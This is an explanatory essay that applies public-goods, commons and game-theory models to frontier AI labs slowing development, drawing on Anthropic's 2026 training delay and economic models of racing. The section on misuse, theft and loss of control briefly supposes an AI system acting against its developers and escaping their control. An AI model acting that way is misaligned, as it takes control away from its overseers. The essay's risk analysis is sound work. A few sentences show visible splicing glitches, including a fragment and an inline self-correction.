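# Collective Restraint among Frontier AI Labs: Public-Goods and Commons Models

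## What does it mean to call restraint by AI labs a public good?

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions), according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic bears most of the burden of the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the delay makes a catastrophe less likely, everybody benefits, including the rivals that kept training.

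Economists have long used the theory of public goods and shared resources, mostly to study lighthouses, fisheries and pollution. The theory also applies to frontier labs, the few organisations that train the most capable AI models. Restraint, for a lab, means developing AI capabilities more slowly than it could, or stopping for a time. The usual word in the 2026 debate is pacing, which means slowing capability progress on purpose so that safety work can keep up. The theory helps explain how labs can all prefer a slower field and still keep racing.

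### What the labs share

Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Street lighting is a *public good*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Her walking under it also does not make it dimmer for him. Fish in the open sea are a *common-pool resource*, or commons, because it is hard to keep boats away and every fish that one crew lands is gone for the others. Both distinctions are matters of degree, according to Ostrom (2009) in her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*.

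Restraint by AI labs can be described as providing a public good or as preserving a commons, depending on what is considered shared. In the public-good model, the shared benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. A lab that makes a disaster less likely cannot limit the benefit to its own staff and shareholders, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. In the commons model, the shared resource is a safety margin, the slack between how fast AI capabilities grow and how fast people learn to control them. Each lab that speeds up uses some of that margin, leaving less for everyone. Fishery managers can at least estimate a stock of fish, but nobody has a good measure of the safety margin, so each lab can easily believe that plenty is left.

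In both readings the lab's decision has an *externality*, an effect on people who had no part in making it. Factory smoke is a harmful externality, and a beekeeper's bees create a beneficial one when they pollinate the orchard next door. A lab that considers only its own interests will ignore the danger it creates for others by racing and the safety it gives them by holding back.

*Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that encourage it:

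- what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute;
- contributing costs a member more than that member gets back from it;
- one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

The same entry describes "constraint cases", in which people contribute by not doing something, such as polluting, rather than by giving money. Restraint by AI labs is a constraint case. In 1916 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that when everyone else refrains from some act, a single person who does it gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. Restraint can also fail so completely that no lab free-rides, because if every lab races there is no restraint to exploit.

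An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone may still dislike the outcome.

### Three games two labs might be playing

Two labs, A and B, can each hold back or race. A lab that holds back loses 4 in sales and competitive position. If both hold back, the fall in risk is worth 6 to each. If only one holds back, the fall in risk is worth *x* to each, so that lab ends up with *x* − 4 while its rival gets *x* without holding back. If both race, both get 0. These numbers are illustrative, but the labs' incentives depend heavily on *x*.

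With *x* = 3 the labs are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. (A's payoff comes first in every cell.)

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A races | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing if B holds back (3 against 2), and also if B races (0 against −1). The same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 0, although both would get 2 if they held back. Knowing exactly what the rival is doing does not change this. Restraint requires different payoffs, for instance through a penalty on racing larger than 1.

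When *x* = 1, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |

Now each lab wants to hold back if the other does (2 against 1) and to race if the other races (0 against −3). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and doubt about each other can trap the labs in racing. With these numbers, a lab should hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that the other will. David Hume described a similar case in the 1730s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each can see that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part.

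With *x* = 5 the labs are playing *chicken*, like two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Racing together is now so bad that a lab would rather hold back alone (1) than race too (0), but it would much prefer that the other lab hold back. In equilibrium one lab holds back and the other races, so their conflict is over which one holds back. Their combined payoff is also higher in that case (6) than when both hold back (4). This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view that chicken is a collective action problem but not a free-rider problem.

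More generally, with a cost of 4 and a joint benefit of 6, the game is a stag hunt if *x* is below 2, a prisoner's dilemma if *x* is between 2 and 4, and chicken if *x* is above 4. So an argument about which game the labs are in is largely an argument about how much safety one lab can achieve by slowing down alone.

Treating safety as a commons gives labs the same incentives as treating restraint as a public good. Suppose both labs get 0 if they both hold back, and racing earns a lab 4 but uses up safety worth 3 to each lab. A lone racer gets 1 and its rival gets −3, while if both race they get −2 each. Every payoff is 2 less than in the prisoner's dilemma table, which leaves the incentives unchanged. But the different baseline changes people's sense of who owes whom. A lab that slows down to contribute to a public good is doing the others a favour and might reasonably ask for something in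 return, whereas if the safety margin is a commons, a lab that races is taking something and might reasonably have to pay.

People dispute which payoff table fits the labs. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some proposals for a pause look more like a stag hunt. Fudan University summarises one in which labs in several countries would stop together, subject to verification, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. This works only if each lab would hold back once it was sure the others would too.

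Public support for a joint slowdown does not show which of the three tables is right, because both labs prefer holding back together to racing together in all of them. The July 2026 letter, in which more than 1,200 AI company employees called for a means of pacing, is therefore consistent with every table. What a lab does when it knows that a rival is holding back would be more informative. Anthropic's six-week delay provides a little evidence of this kind, but a short delay by one lab out of several is a weak test.

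Anthropic's own choice is odd on the first two tables, where a lab whose rival races should race as well. Perhaps its leaders believe that one lab's restraint buys a lot of safety. Or perhaps restraint costs less than it appears to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying both that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. A lab that recruits better because it is careful gets some of its money back. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but share prices move for many reasons and this one fact is not worth much.)

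The tables give both labs the same payoffs, but real labs probably disagree about the danger. If A has the payoffs of a stag hunt and B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does. A expects this, so it races too. The tables also count only what the labs themselves gain and leave out everyone else's safety, so an amount of restraint that is ideal for the labs could still be too little for the rest of the world.

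### Why it matters that there are few labs

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups supply themselves with shared goods more easily than large ones. A member will pay for the good alone if its own gain is larger than the whole cost. This condition is *F* × *V* > *C*, where *V* is the group's total gain, *F* is the fraction that goes to one member and *C* is the cost. If the good costs 4 and is worth 12 to a group of two equal members, each gains 6 and would pay for it alone, but in a group of six each gains only 2 and none would. Olson called a group "privileged" if it contains at least one member who would gain by paying alone.

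The labs in the chicken table form what Olson called a privileged group, because either lab gains 5 from its own restraint and gives up 4. Olson thought such groups do better than others but still provide too little of the good. The member that provides it stops at the amount that is best for itself, ignoring how much the others would benefit from more, and the member with the most at stake bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

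The arithmetic above does not apply directly to AI, because it relies on the members dividing a fixed gain, and labs do not divide a lower risk of catastrophe. If a seventh lab benefits from the lower risk, the other six benefit no less. For a good like that, a larger group does not by itself make any member less willing to contribute, and it may bring in more members who are able to. Oliver, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, made the related argument against Olson's followers that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute.

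I would not be the right inference, then, that six labs must do better than sixty because each has a bigger slice.

 

(Correction: that last sentence should begin "It would not be the right inference".)

The frontier labs at the end of 2026 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four companies whose employees Axios names among the signatories of the July letter. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, follow some way behind. With so few labs, each can also watch the others fairly closely, and their leaders can talk. Talk alone does some good. Ostrom reports laboratory experiments in which people who could communicate took less from a commons than isolated, anonymous players did. The third condition for free-riding, that one member's choice has little effect on the others, is also doubtful when the member is one of four.

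But the group stays small only briefly. ABC News reports that Amodei estimates American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay concerns a handful of companies, but a two-year halt would concern every developer that could reach the frontier in that time, which is a larger and more varied group.

### Where the analogy strains

Restraint is harder to observe than a public good such as a streetlight. A lab's restraint is the difference between its actual speed and the speed it would otherwise have chosen, and outsiders never see the second speed. A company could therefore present a delay it needed anyway as restraint. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would need a credible way to show that the labs had slowed. It also quotes the mathematician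 Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company's call was genuine.

The definition of pacing is unsettled. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines it as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. A lab whose safety work went quickly could meet Amodei's definition without delaying its progress to any given capability level.

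People want lower risk rather than slowness itself, and extra time lowers risk only if someone uses it well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to develop serious preventative controls, which in his view still seemed to be missing.

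### The case against slowing

The argument so far depends on restraint being good for everyone, which many people dispute. This disagreement matters more for a public good than for an ordinary one, because nobody can opt out. Someone who wants faster AI has to live with the slower pace that others have arranged.

The most direct objection is that delay postpones benefits. Amodei, though in favour of pacing, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean a great many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. He answers that progress would still feel fast, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of catastrophe,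 multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, exceeds the value of the benefits postponed. People who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in five will disagree about whether slowing meets that condition, and a payoff table cannot resolve their disagreement.

Others object that careful developers would cede ground to less careful ones. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the frontier passes to developers whom American rules do not reach. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who argued that a global pacing body would fail to constrain China and leave the United States more vulnerable. This seems to me

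rit more weight against a long halt than against a delay of a few weeks, which is well within the lead that Amodei describes. It is also partly a claim about the payoffs of Chinese labs, on which outsiders have little evidence.

Some critics also suspect that slowing protects incumbents. The AI Daily Brief reports that one major reaction to the July letter was that companies already at the frontier were asking the government to hold back everyone else. Olson's theory gives this suspicion some support. One of his examples of restraint in a small group is a few firms that limit output to keep prices up. The higher price is a shared good for the firms, and their customers pay for it. The payoff tables look the same whether two companies are avoiding a catastrophe or running a cartel. A limit that applies only above a high capability level would at least bind the leaders first, although it would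 also shield them from anyone trying to overtake them.

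## Does the danger depend on the fastest lab or on all labs together?

Which game two labs are playing depends on *x*, the value each lab gets from one lab's restraint while the other races. That value depends on how the labs' separate efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of the contributions to it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives. With a *weakest-link* good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and with a *best-shot* good, the largest does.

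The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If attackers will climb over the lowest point, safety depends only on the height there. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

In the table, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the amounts that *n* members contribute, and *Q* is what everyone gets. The last two columns show each rule applied to the two-lab game, in which holding back lowers a lab's payoff by 4 and joint restraint is worth 6 to each lab.

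| Rule | Formula | *x* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | *Q* = min(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) | 0 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | *Q* = max(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) | 6 | Chicken |

Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Nobody can free-ride under the weakest-link rule, because a member who contributes less lowers the total to his own level. Under the best-shot rule, everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments where people contributed in turn.

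Real cases are less encouraging for labs facing a weakest-link danger. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since one country that kept the disease could have spoiled the whole effort. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, for a one-time cost of about $100 million beyond the cost of ordinary disease control. Yet governments gave little beyond their mandatory contributions, and the programme nearly failed.

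Labs also compete with each other, a problem that countries fighting smallpox did not have. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who each choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, which wins a larger share of the prize. But if any rival goes past a danger level that nobody knows in advance, all of them suffer the catastrophe. A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival loses market share without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all of them are equally loose. How loose they can be depends only on the lab that most wants to win. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium.

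Competition for sales can turn the two-lab game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *x* is 0, as the weakest-link rule implies, but a lab that races alone also takes sales worth 3 from its careful rival. That lab now gets 3, compared with 2 if both labs show restraint. Trust between the labs no longer solves the problem, because each lab does better by racing even if it expects the other to hold back.

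Judging by Polborn's and Varian's models, the number of AI labs probably matters less than whether a newcomer is more reckless than the labs already at the frontier. Polborn adds rivals while leaving the most reckless one as reckless as before. In his model, if the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, recklessness is greatest with two rivals, because in a larger field a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. Varian supposes that effort is harder for some people than for others, so a bigger group is likelier to include someone who finds care very burdensome. He therefore finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join.

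### Three labs at 10% each

Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The probability that all three avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which leaves a risk of 27.1%. If one lab stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls by almost a third, to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If three labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the benefits of restraint roughly add up. The first lab to stop cuts the total risk by 8.1 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by 10. These differences grow as the labs become more dangerous. If each lab had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first to stop would lower the total risk only from 87.5% to 75%, while the last would lower it from 50% to zero. So when every lab is very dangerous, even independent risks start to resemble a weakest-link problem.

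Independence is a strong assumption, because labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods to train and test their models. Suppose instead that all three labs rely on one safety technique, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would make any of their systems catastrophic. Total risk is then 10% whether one, two or three labs are running, so a lab that stops doesn't reduce the risk unless all the others stop too.

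The truth could easily lie in between. If a shared flaw has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and independent failures bring each lab's risk up to 10%, the total is 19.2% with three labs and 14.7% with two. One lab's restraint is then worth 4.5 points, a little over half of what it was worth with full independence. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* includes a formula for goods of this intermediate kind:

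*Q* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ

Here *q*₁ is the smallest contribution, *q*ₙ is the largest, and each *w* is a weight. The formula is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link model if *w*₁ is 1 and the rest are zero. For restraint by AI labs, the weights are probably largest for the least careful labs and small but above zero for the others.

A capability threshold is a purer example of a weakest-link problem. Suppose danger begins when anyone builds an AI that can, say, design a pandemic virus. The date that matters is then when the first lab crosses that threshold. If two labs are tied for the lead, either can pause for a year without delaying that date. A lab that is ahead can delay it by pausing, but only by as much as its lead.

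In a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman devised in 2016, the danger depends only on the fastest lab. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model. Safety precautions slow a team down, the first team to finish wins, and the winner's precautions alone determine the chance of disaster. A careless team that comes third does no harm, because the race is already over. In Polborn's model, such a team could destroy everyone, because all the rivals end up with a product.

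The answer depends partly on whether the first very powerful AI ends the competition. If it does, perhaps because its owner can stop everyone else, a careful lab has some reason to stay in front, since slowing down could let someone worse take the decisive position. If several labs reach similar capabilities within months of each other and keep selling their systems, the danger depends most on the least careful one. The second case looks closer to the situation in late 2026, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account. But a sudden acceleration could still turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

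### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Different dangers from AI follow different rules, and one lab's restraint can be valuable against one of them and nearly useless against another.

*Misuse of released models* is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone determined to get help with a weapon will try several models and use whichever helps most. If one capable model without effective safeguards is free to download, the other models' refusals do little to stop him. Each lab's safeguards do more against casual offenders, who may give up after the first refusal.

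*Theft of model weights* follows the weakest-link rule too. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief needs only one copy, so he will look for the worst-protected lab with a model worth stealing. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in the weakest-link class, presumably for the same reason. Restraint helps in one way, since nobody can steal a model that a lab has not trained. But the thief can still steal from a rival that has trained an equally good model and guards it badly.

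*Loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, is the hardest to classify. If such failures come from accidents in particular training runs, the risks are largely independent and every lab that holds back removes some danger. If they come from a flaw in methods that all the labs use, the shared-flaw calculation applies. If the first system to escape control would quickly dominate everything else, the leading lab's precautions matter most. Disagreements about whether a single lab should pause may come from different views about which of these cases applies, even among people who give the same overall estimate of the risk.

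### Safety research

Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one lab publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other lab can use the method at no cost to the first. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, an American foundation, paid for research on both main vaccines, which doctors now use around the world. One country will supply a good like this alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, which is also Olson's condition for a privileged group.

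*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawn up by AI scientists from several countries, identifies some research that developers would benefit from sharing widely. Such research gives a lab a way to do good by pausing even when the danger follows the weakest-link rule. The pause itself may not postpone the danger at all, but if the lab's researchers use it to work on a technique that rivals then adopt, the rivals' systems become safer too. How much a pause like Anthropic's helps may therefore depend more on what the lab publishes afterwards than on how long it stops.

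Several things weaken the comparison with vaccines. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety work also advances capabilities or requires very capable models. A lab may then have good reasons to keep its results private. They also note that labs can share safety knowledge but not the computing power, money and specialists needed to produce it. For example, a researcher hired by one lab is unavailable to the others.

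One lab can develop a safety method for everyone, but each lab has to apply it to its own models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. If the danger is a weakest-link one, a lab that doesn't adopt them sets the level of safety for all.

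### Mutual restraint

Some shared goods consist of everyone refraining from a particular act. Scott Barrett calls this category "mutual restraint" in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and his examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing. The category describes what people contribute, while Hirshleifer's rules describe how contributions combine, so the same good can be classified both ways. A nuclear test ban does some good even if one country breaks it, because there are still fewer tests, but a taboo on using nuclear weapons might not survive a single violation.

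*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces Barrett's summary table, which lists treaties, norms and customary law as the means of supplying mutual restraint. Countries do not need to fund restraint jointly, but it is difficult to enforce. With best-shot goods, countries may have to agree on who pays, but enforcement is not normally a problem because the supplier wants the good anyway.

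Grace applies the scheme to a future in which governments lead AI development. She treats the technical problem of making a superintelligent AI safe as a best-shot good, which some country would probably try hard to supply if there were no race. In her view, mutual restraint is needed both to avoid the race and to stop countries from seizing the benefits of such an AI for themselves. If she is right, money and talent could do much to solve the technical problem without reducing the racing.

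Barrett's category can include restraint whose benefits are disputed, and this weakness matters for AI. In the same book, he argued that bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement are also global public goods. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing it, objected that nobody knows how many people have an informed opinion on these techniques, or any opinion, and that Barrett relied on a handful of pessimistic predictions to show that they are dangerous. In Anomaly's view, the public-goods framework is appealing because it concerns outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Avoiding human extinction is clearly such an outcome, but slowing the AI industry is not, because people who expect faster progress to bring earlier cures would count it as a loss. It is therefore safer to call the reduction in catastrophic risk the public good, and to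 treat restraint as one disputed way of producing it.

### Is the safety margin like a pasture?

The commons model treats restraint as leaving a shared resource alone. Its best-known version is by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay in *Science*. Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of almost +1. The herdsmen all share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

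With four equal herdsmen, each bears a quarter of the damage from overgrazing, so he keeps adding animals as long as the total damage from one more is less than four times his gain. A lab deciding whether to speed up faces a similar comparison, except that each lab would bear a catastrophe in full. The lab still leaves out the loss to the billions of people outside it, so Hardin's conclusion that private and common interests diverge holds. However, a lab that believed the danger was large would have a much stronger selfish reason to stop than a herdsman does.

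The safety margin does resemble grass in one respect, since it can grow back. Suppose the margin is 12 units, safety research adds 2 a month, and three labs each use up 1 a month. The margin shrinks by 1 a month and is gone in a year. If one lab stops, the margin holds steady, and if two stop, it recovers.

But this arithmetic holds only if the labs' progress adds up. Unlike cows on a commons, which can't eat the same grass, two labs can make the same discovery, so the second to reach a given capability reduces the margin little further. The margin then depends mostly on the leading lab. Progress adds up only to the extent that labs build on each other's results, or that each new system brings another chance of an accident.

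A pasture also grows back by itself once the herd has gone, whereas the safety margin grows only if people do safety research. Some of that research needs advanced models, so a little more capabilities development can occasionally increase the margin. This is the serious part of the case for developing capabilities and safety together, although it is also a convenient argument for any lab that wants to continue development.

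LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, offer a formal model with a promising title. They wanted to know when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Their population has 100 researchers, who work in groups of up to 20. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows the norm, at a cost *c*, or ignores it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, nobody in it loses anything further. If too few do, then with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. Both *r* and *m* describe the danger as people perceive it. On average, someone who follows the norm gets

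- 1 − *c* if the group reaches the threshold;
- 1 − *rm* − *c* if it does not.

Someone who ignores the norm gets *c* more in either case. The researchers occasionally compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, though they sometimes experiment at random.

Following the norm is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to bring the group to the threshold. If *c* = 0.1, *rm* = 0.4 and half the group is enough to reach it, a researcher whose choice is decisive gets 0.9 by following the norm and 0.6 by ignoring it. Otherwise, following the norm lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.1. So it is worthwhile when the chance of being decisive is above 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the others choose independently and are all equally likely to follow the norm, that chance can reach 44% in a group of four but never exceeds about 18% in a group of 20.

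LaCroix and Mohseni find throughout their model that cooperation does better when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small and when people think failure would be likely and harmful. Often there are two stable outcomes, one in which nearly everyone ignores the norm and one in which followers and free-riders coexist, and the population may spend most of its time in the first. Researchers may therefore never reach the cooperative outcome, even though it is stable. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend, among other things, working through small, decentralised groups and not bundling many demands into one agreement.

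The advice about small groups makes sense for guidelines inside a laboratory or a university department, but it applies poorly to catastrophic risk. Each group in the model suffers only from its own failure, whereas a small group of careful labs would still suffer from a catastrophe that began outside it. The result on perceived danger applies better, since a lab whose leaders think the risk is tiny has little reason to hold back in any of these models.

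Despite the title, the model describes a public good with a threshold. It isn't a commons in the economist's sense, because there is no stock that members use up or that grows back. If every member has to follow the norm for the group to succeed, the good is a weakest-link good. If one member is enough, it is close to a best-shot good.

The pasture comparison fails most clearly when what a lab releases is information. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using AI's informational layers costs nothing and leaves no less for others, while providing them remains expensive. The paper is about people who take from shared models without giving anything back, but the same property has a worse consequence when the information is dangerous. Once a lab has published a method for making models more capable, or people have downloaded its weights, any number of people can use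 them and the lab cannot take them back.

A herdsman who has overgrazed a pasture can remove his animals and wait for the grass to recover. Rules like those Ostrom studied in long-lived commons can limit how many animals return, but no rule can make researchers everywhere forget a technique. A lab that withholds a dangerous method can therefore prevent harm that it could not undo by showing restraint a year after publication, unless a rival finds the method in the meantime.

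## Why would a lab that wants a slower field keep racing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark described the situation as a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026), though the company did not call for an immediate pause by one lab alone. OpenAI states in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

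The leaders of a lab can sincerely want a slower field and still conclude that their own lab should go fast, though some of what labs say about wanting a slowdown may be public relations. A recent economic model quantifies the reasons for going fast.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a few labs during the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) goes into making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A lab that does more capability research reaches the end of the period sooner, but with diminishing returns, so cutting that share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22.

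Keeping a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds. Going slower therefore means more months of exposure but also more safety knowledge at each level, and with Gan's baseline numbers the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the extra exposure raises it.

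A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a commercial prize, which Gan sets at 3*B*. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. The payoff that each lab tries to maximise is

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + 3*B* × *p*)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard from all the labs together, *T* is the number of months until this lab arrives, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning the prize. The first factor is the probability that nobody causes a catastrophe. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 25% chance of no catastrophe.

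Now suppose three labs are tied in a race, and one considers arriving a month later. The delay itself would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25%. It would also lower the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a drop of one-twentieth. Because the prize makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, this would reduce the payoff by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

In return, everyone becomes a little safer. Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative hazard if all three labs delayed by one more month. A lab that delays alone achieves only a third of *V*, because the other two carry on as before. It accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

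The general condition needs three more symbols. *N* is the number of labs. The Greek letter κ measures how strongly the market rewards a head start: each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Finally, π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain between them, here 3*B* out of 6*B*, or 0.5. (It has nothing to do with circles.) A racing lab accepts the month if

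*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule, which binds every lab at once, changes the calculation on both sides. All the labs arrive a month later, so the full *V* counts. Nobody's odds of winning the prize change, so the only cost is the discounting. The labs as a group should therefore accept the month whenever

*V* ≥ *r*

With three labs, that threshold is 0.25% a month, against 8.25% (Gan rounds to 8.3) for a lab deciding alone. The lab deciding alone therefore requires 33 times as much safety for the same month. Of its 8.25 percentage points, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the other two labs, and 7.5 from the prize.

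These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, and the change in the probability of catastrophe is smaller. At the racing speed, a month's delay by all three labs would lower that probability from 75% to about 73%. One lab delaying alone would raise everyone's chance of survival from 25% to about 25.7%. That relative gain of 2.75% equals what the lab loses by waiting the month, so it has no reason to change its speed.

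The labs in this model all use the same hazard figures, and none is reckless or mistaken about the danger. All of them would get higher payoffs under a common rule.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The gap between the two thresholds makes an enormous difference to speed, as these results from Gan's baseline show.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
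|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

After 69 months, even a research share of 0.06% would give a lab more compute for research than its entire initial stock, because Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which is nearly 3,000-fold growth over that period. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at that rate through almost six years of restraint, since much of the demand comes from the race itself. If they bought fewer, the same rule would take longer.

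The third row is probably closer to what a government would consider. Even with the best constant research share, a year's delay leaves the risk close to one half. The common rule here is also only the best rule for the labs. The best rule for everyone would also take into account the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, which favours going slower, and customers' desire for better models, which favours going faster.

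### How much of this is the prize?

Gan's main result is that the contest for the prize explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. The same model also gives a figure of 39% for this share, and the four combinations of the two causes show why.

| Chance of catastrophe | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | 75% | 12% |
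| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | 6% |

The risk is 75% when the labs race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the reward for speed then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the reward for speed accounts for 65% of the gap.

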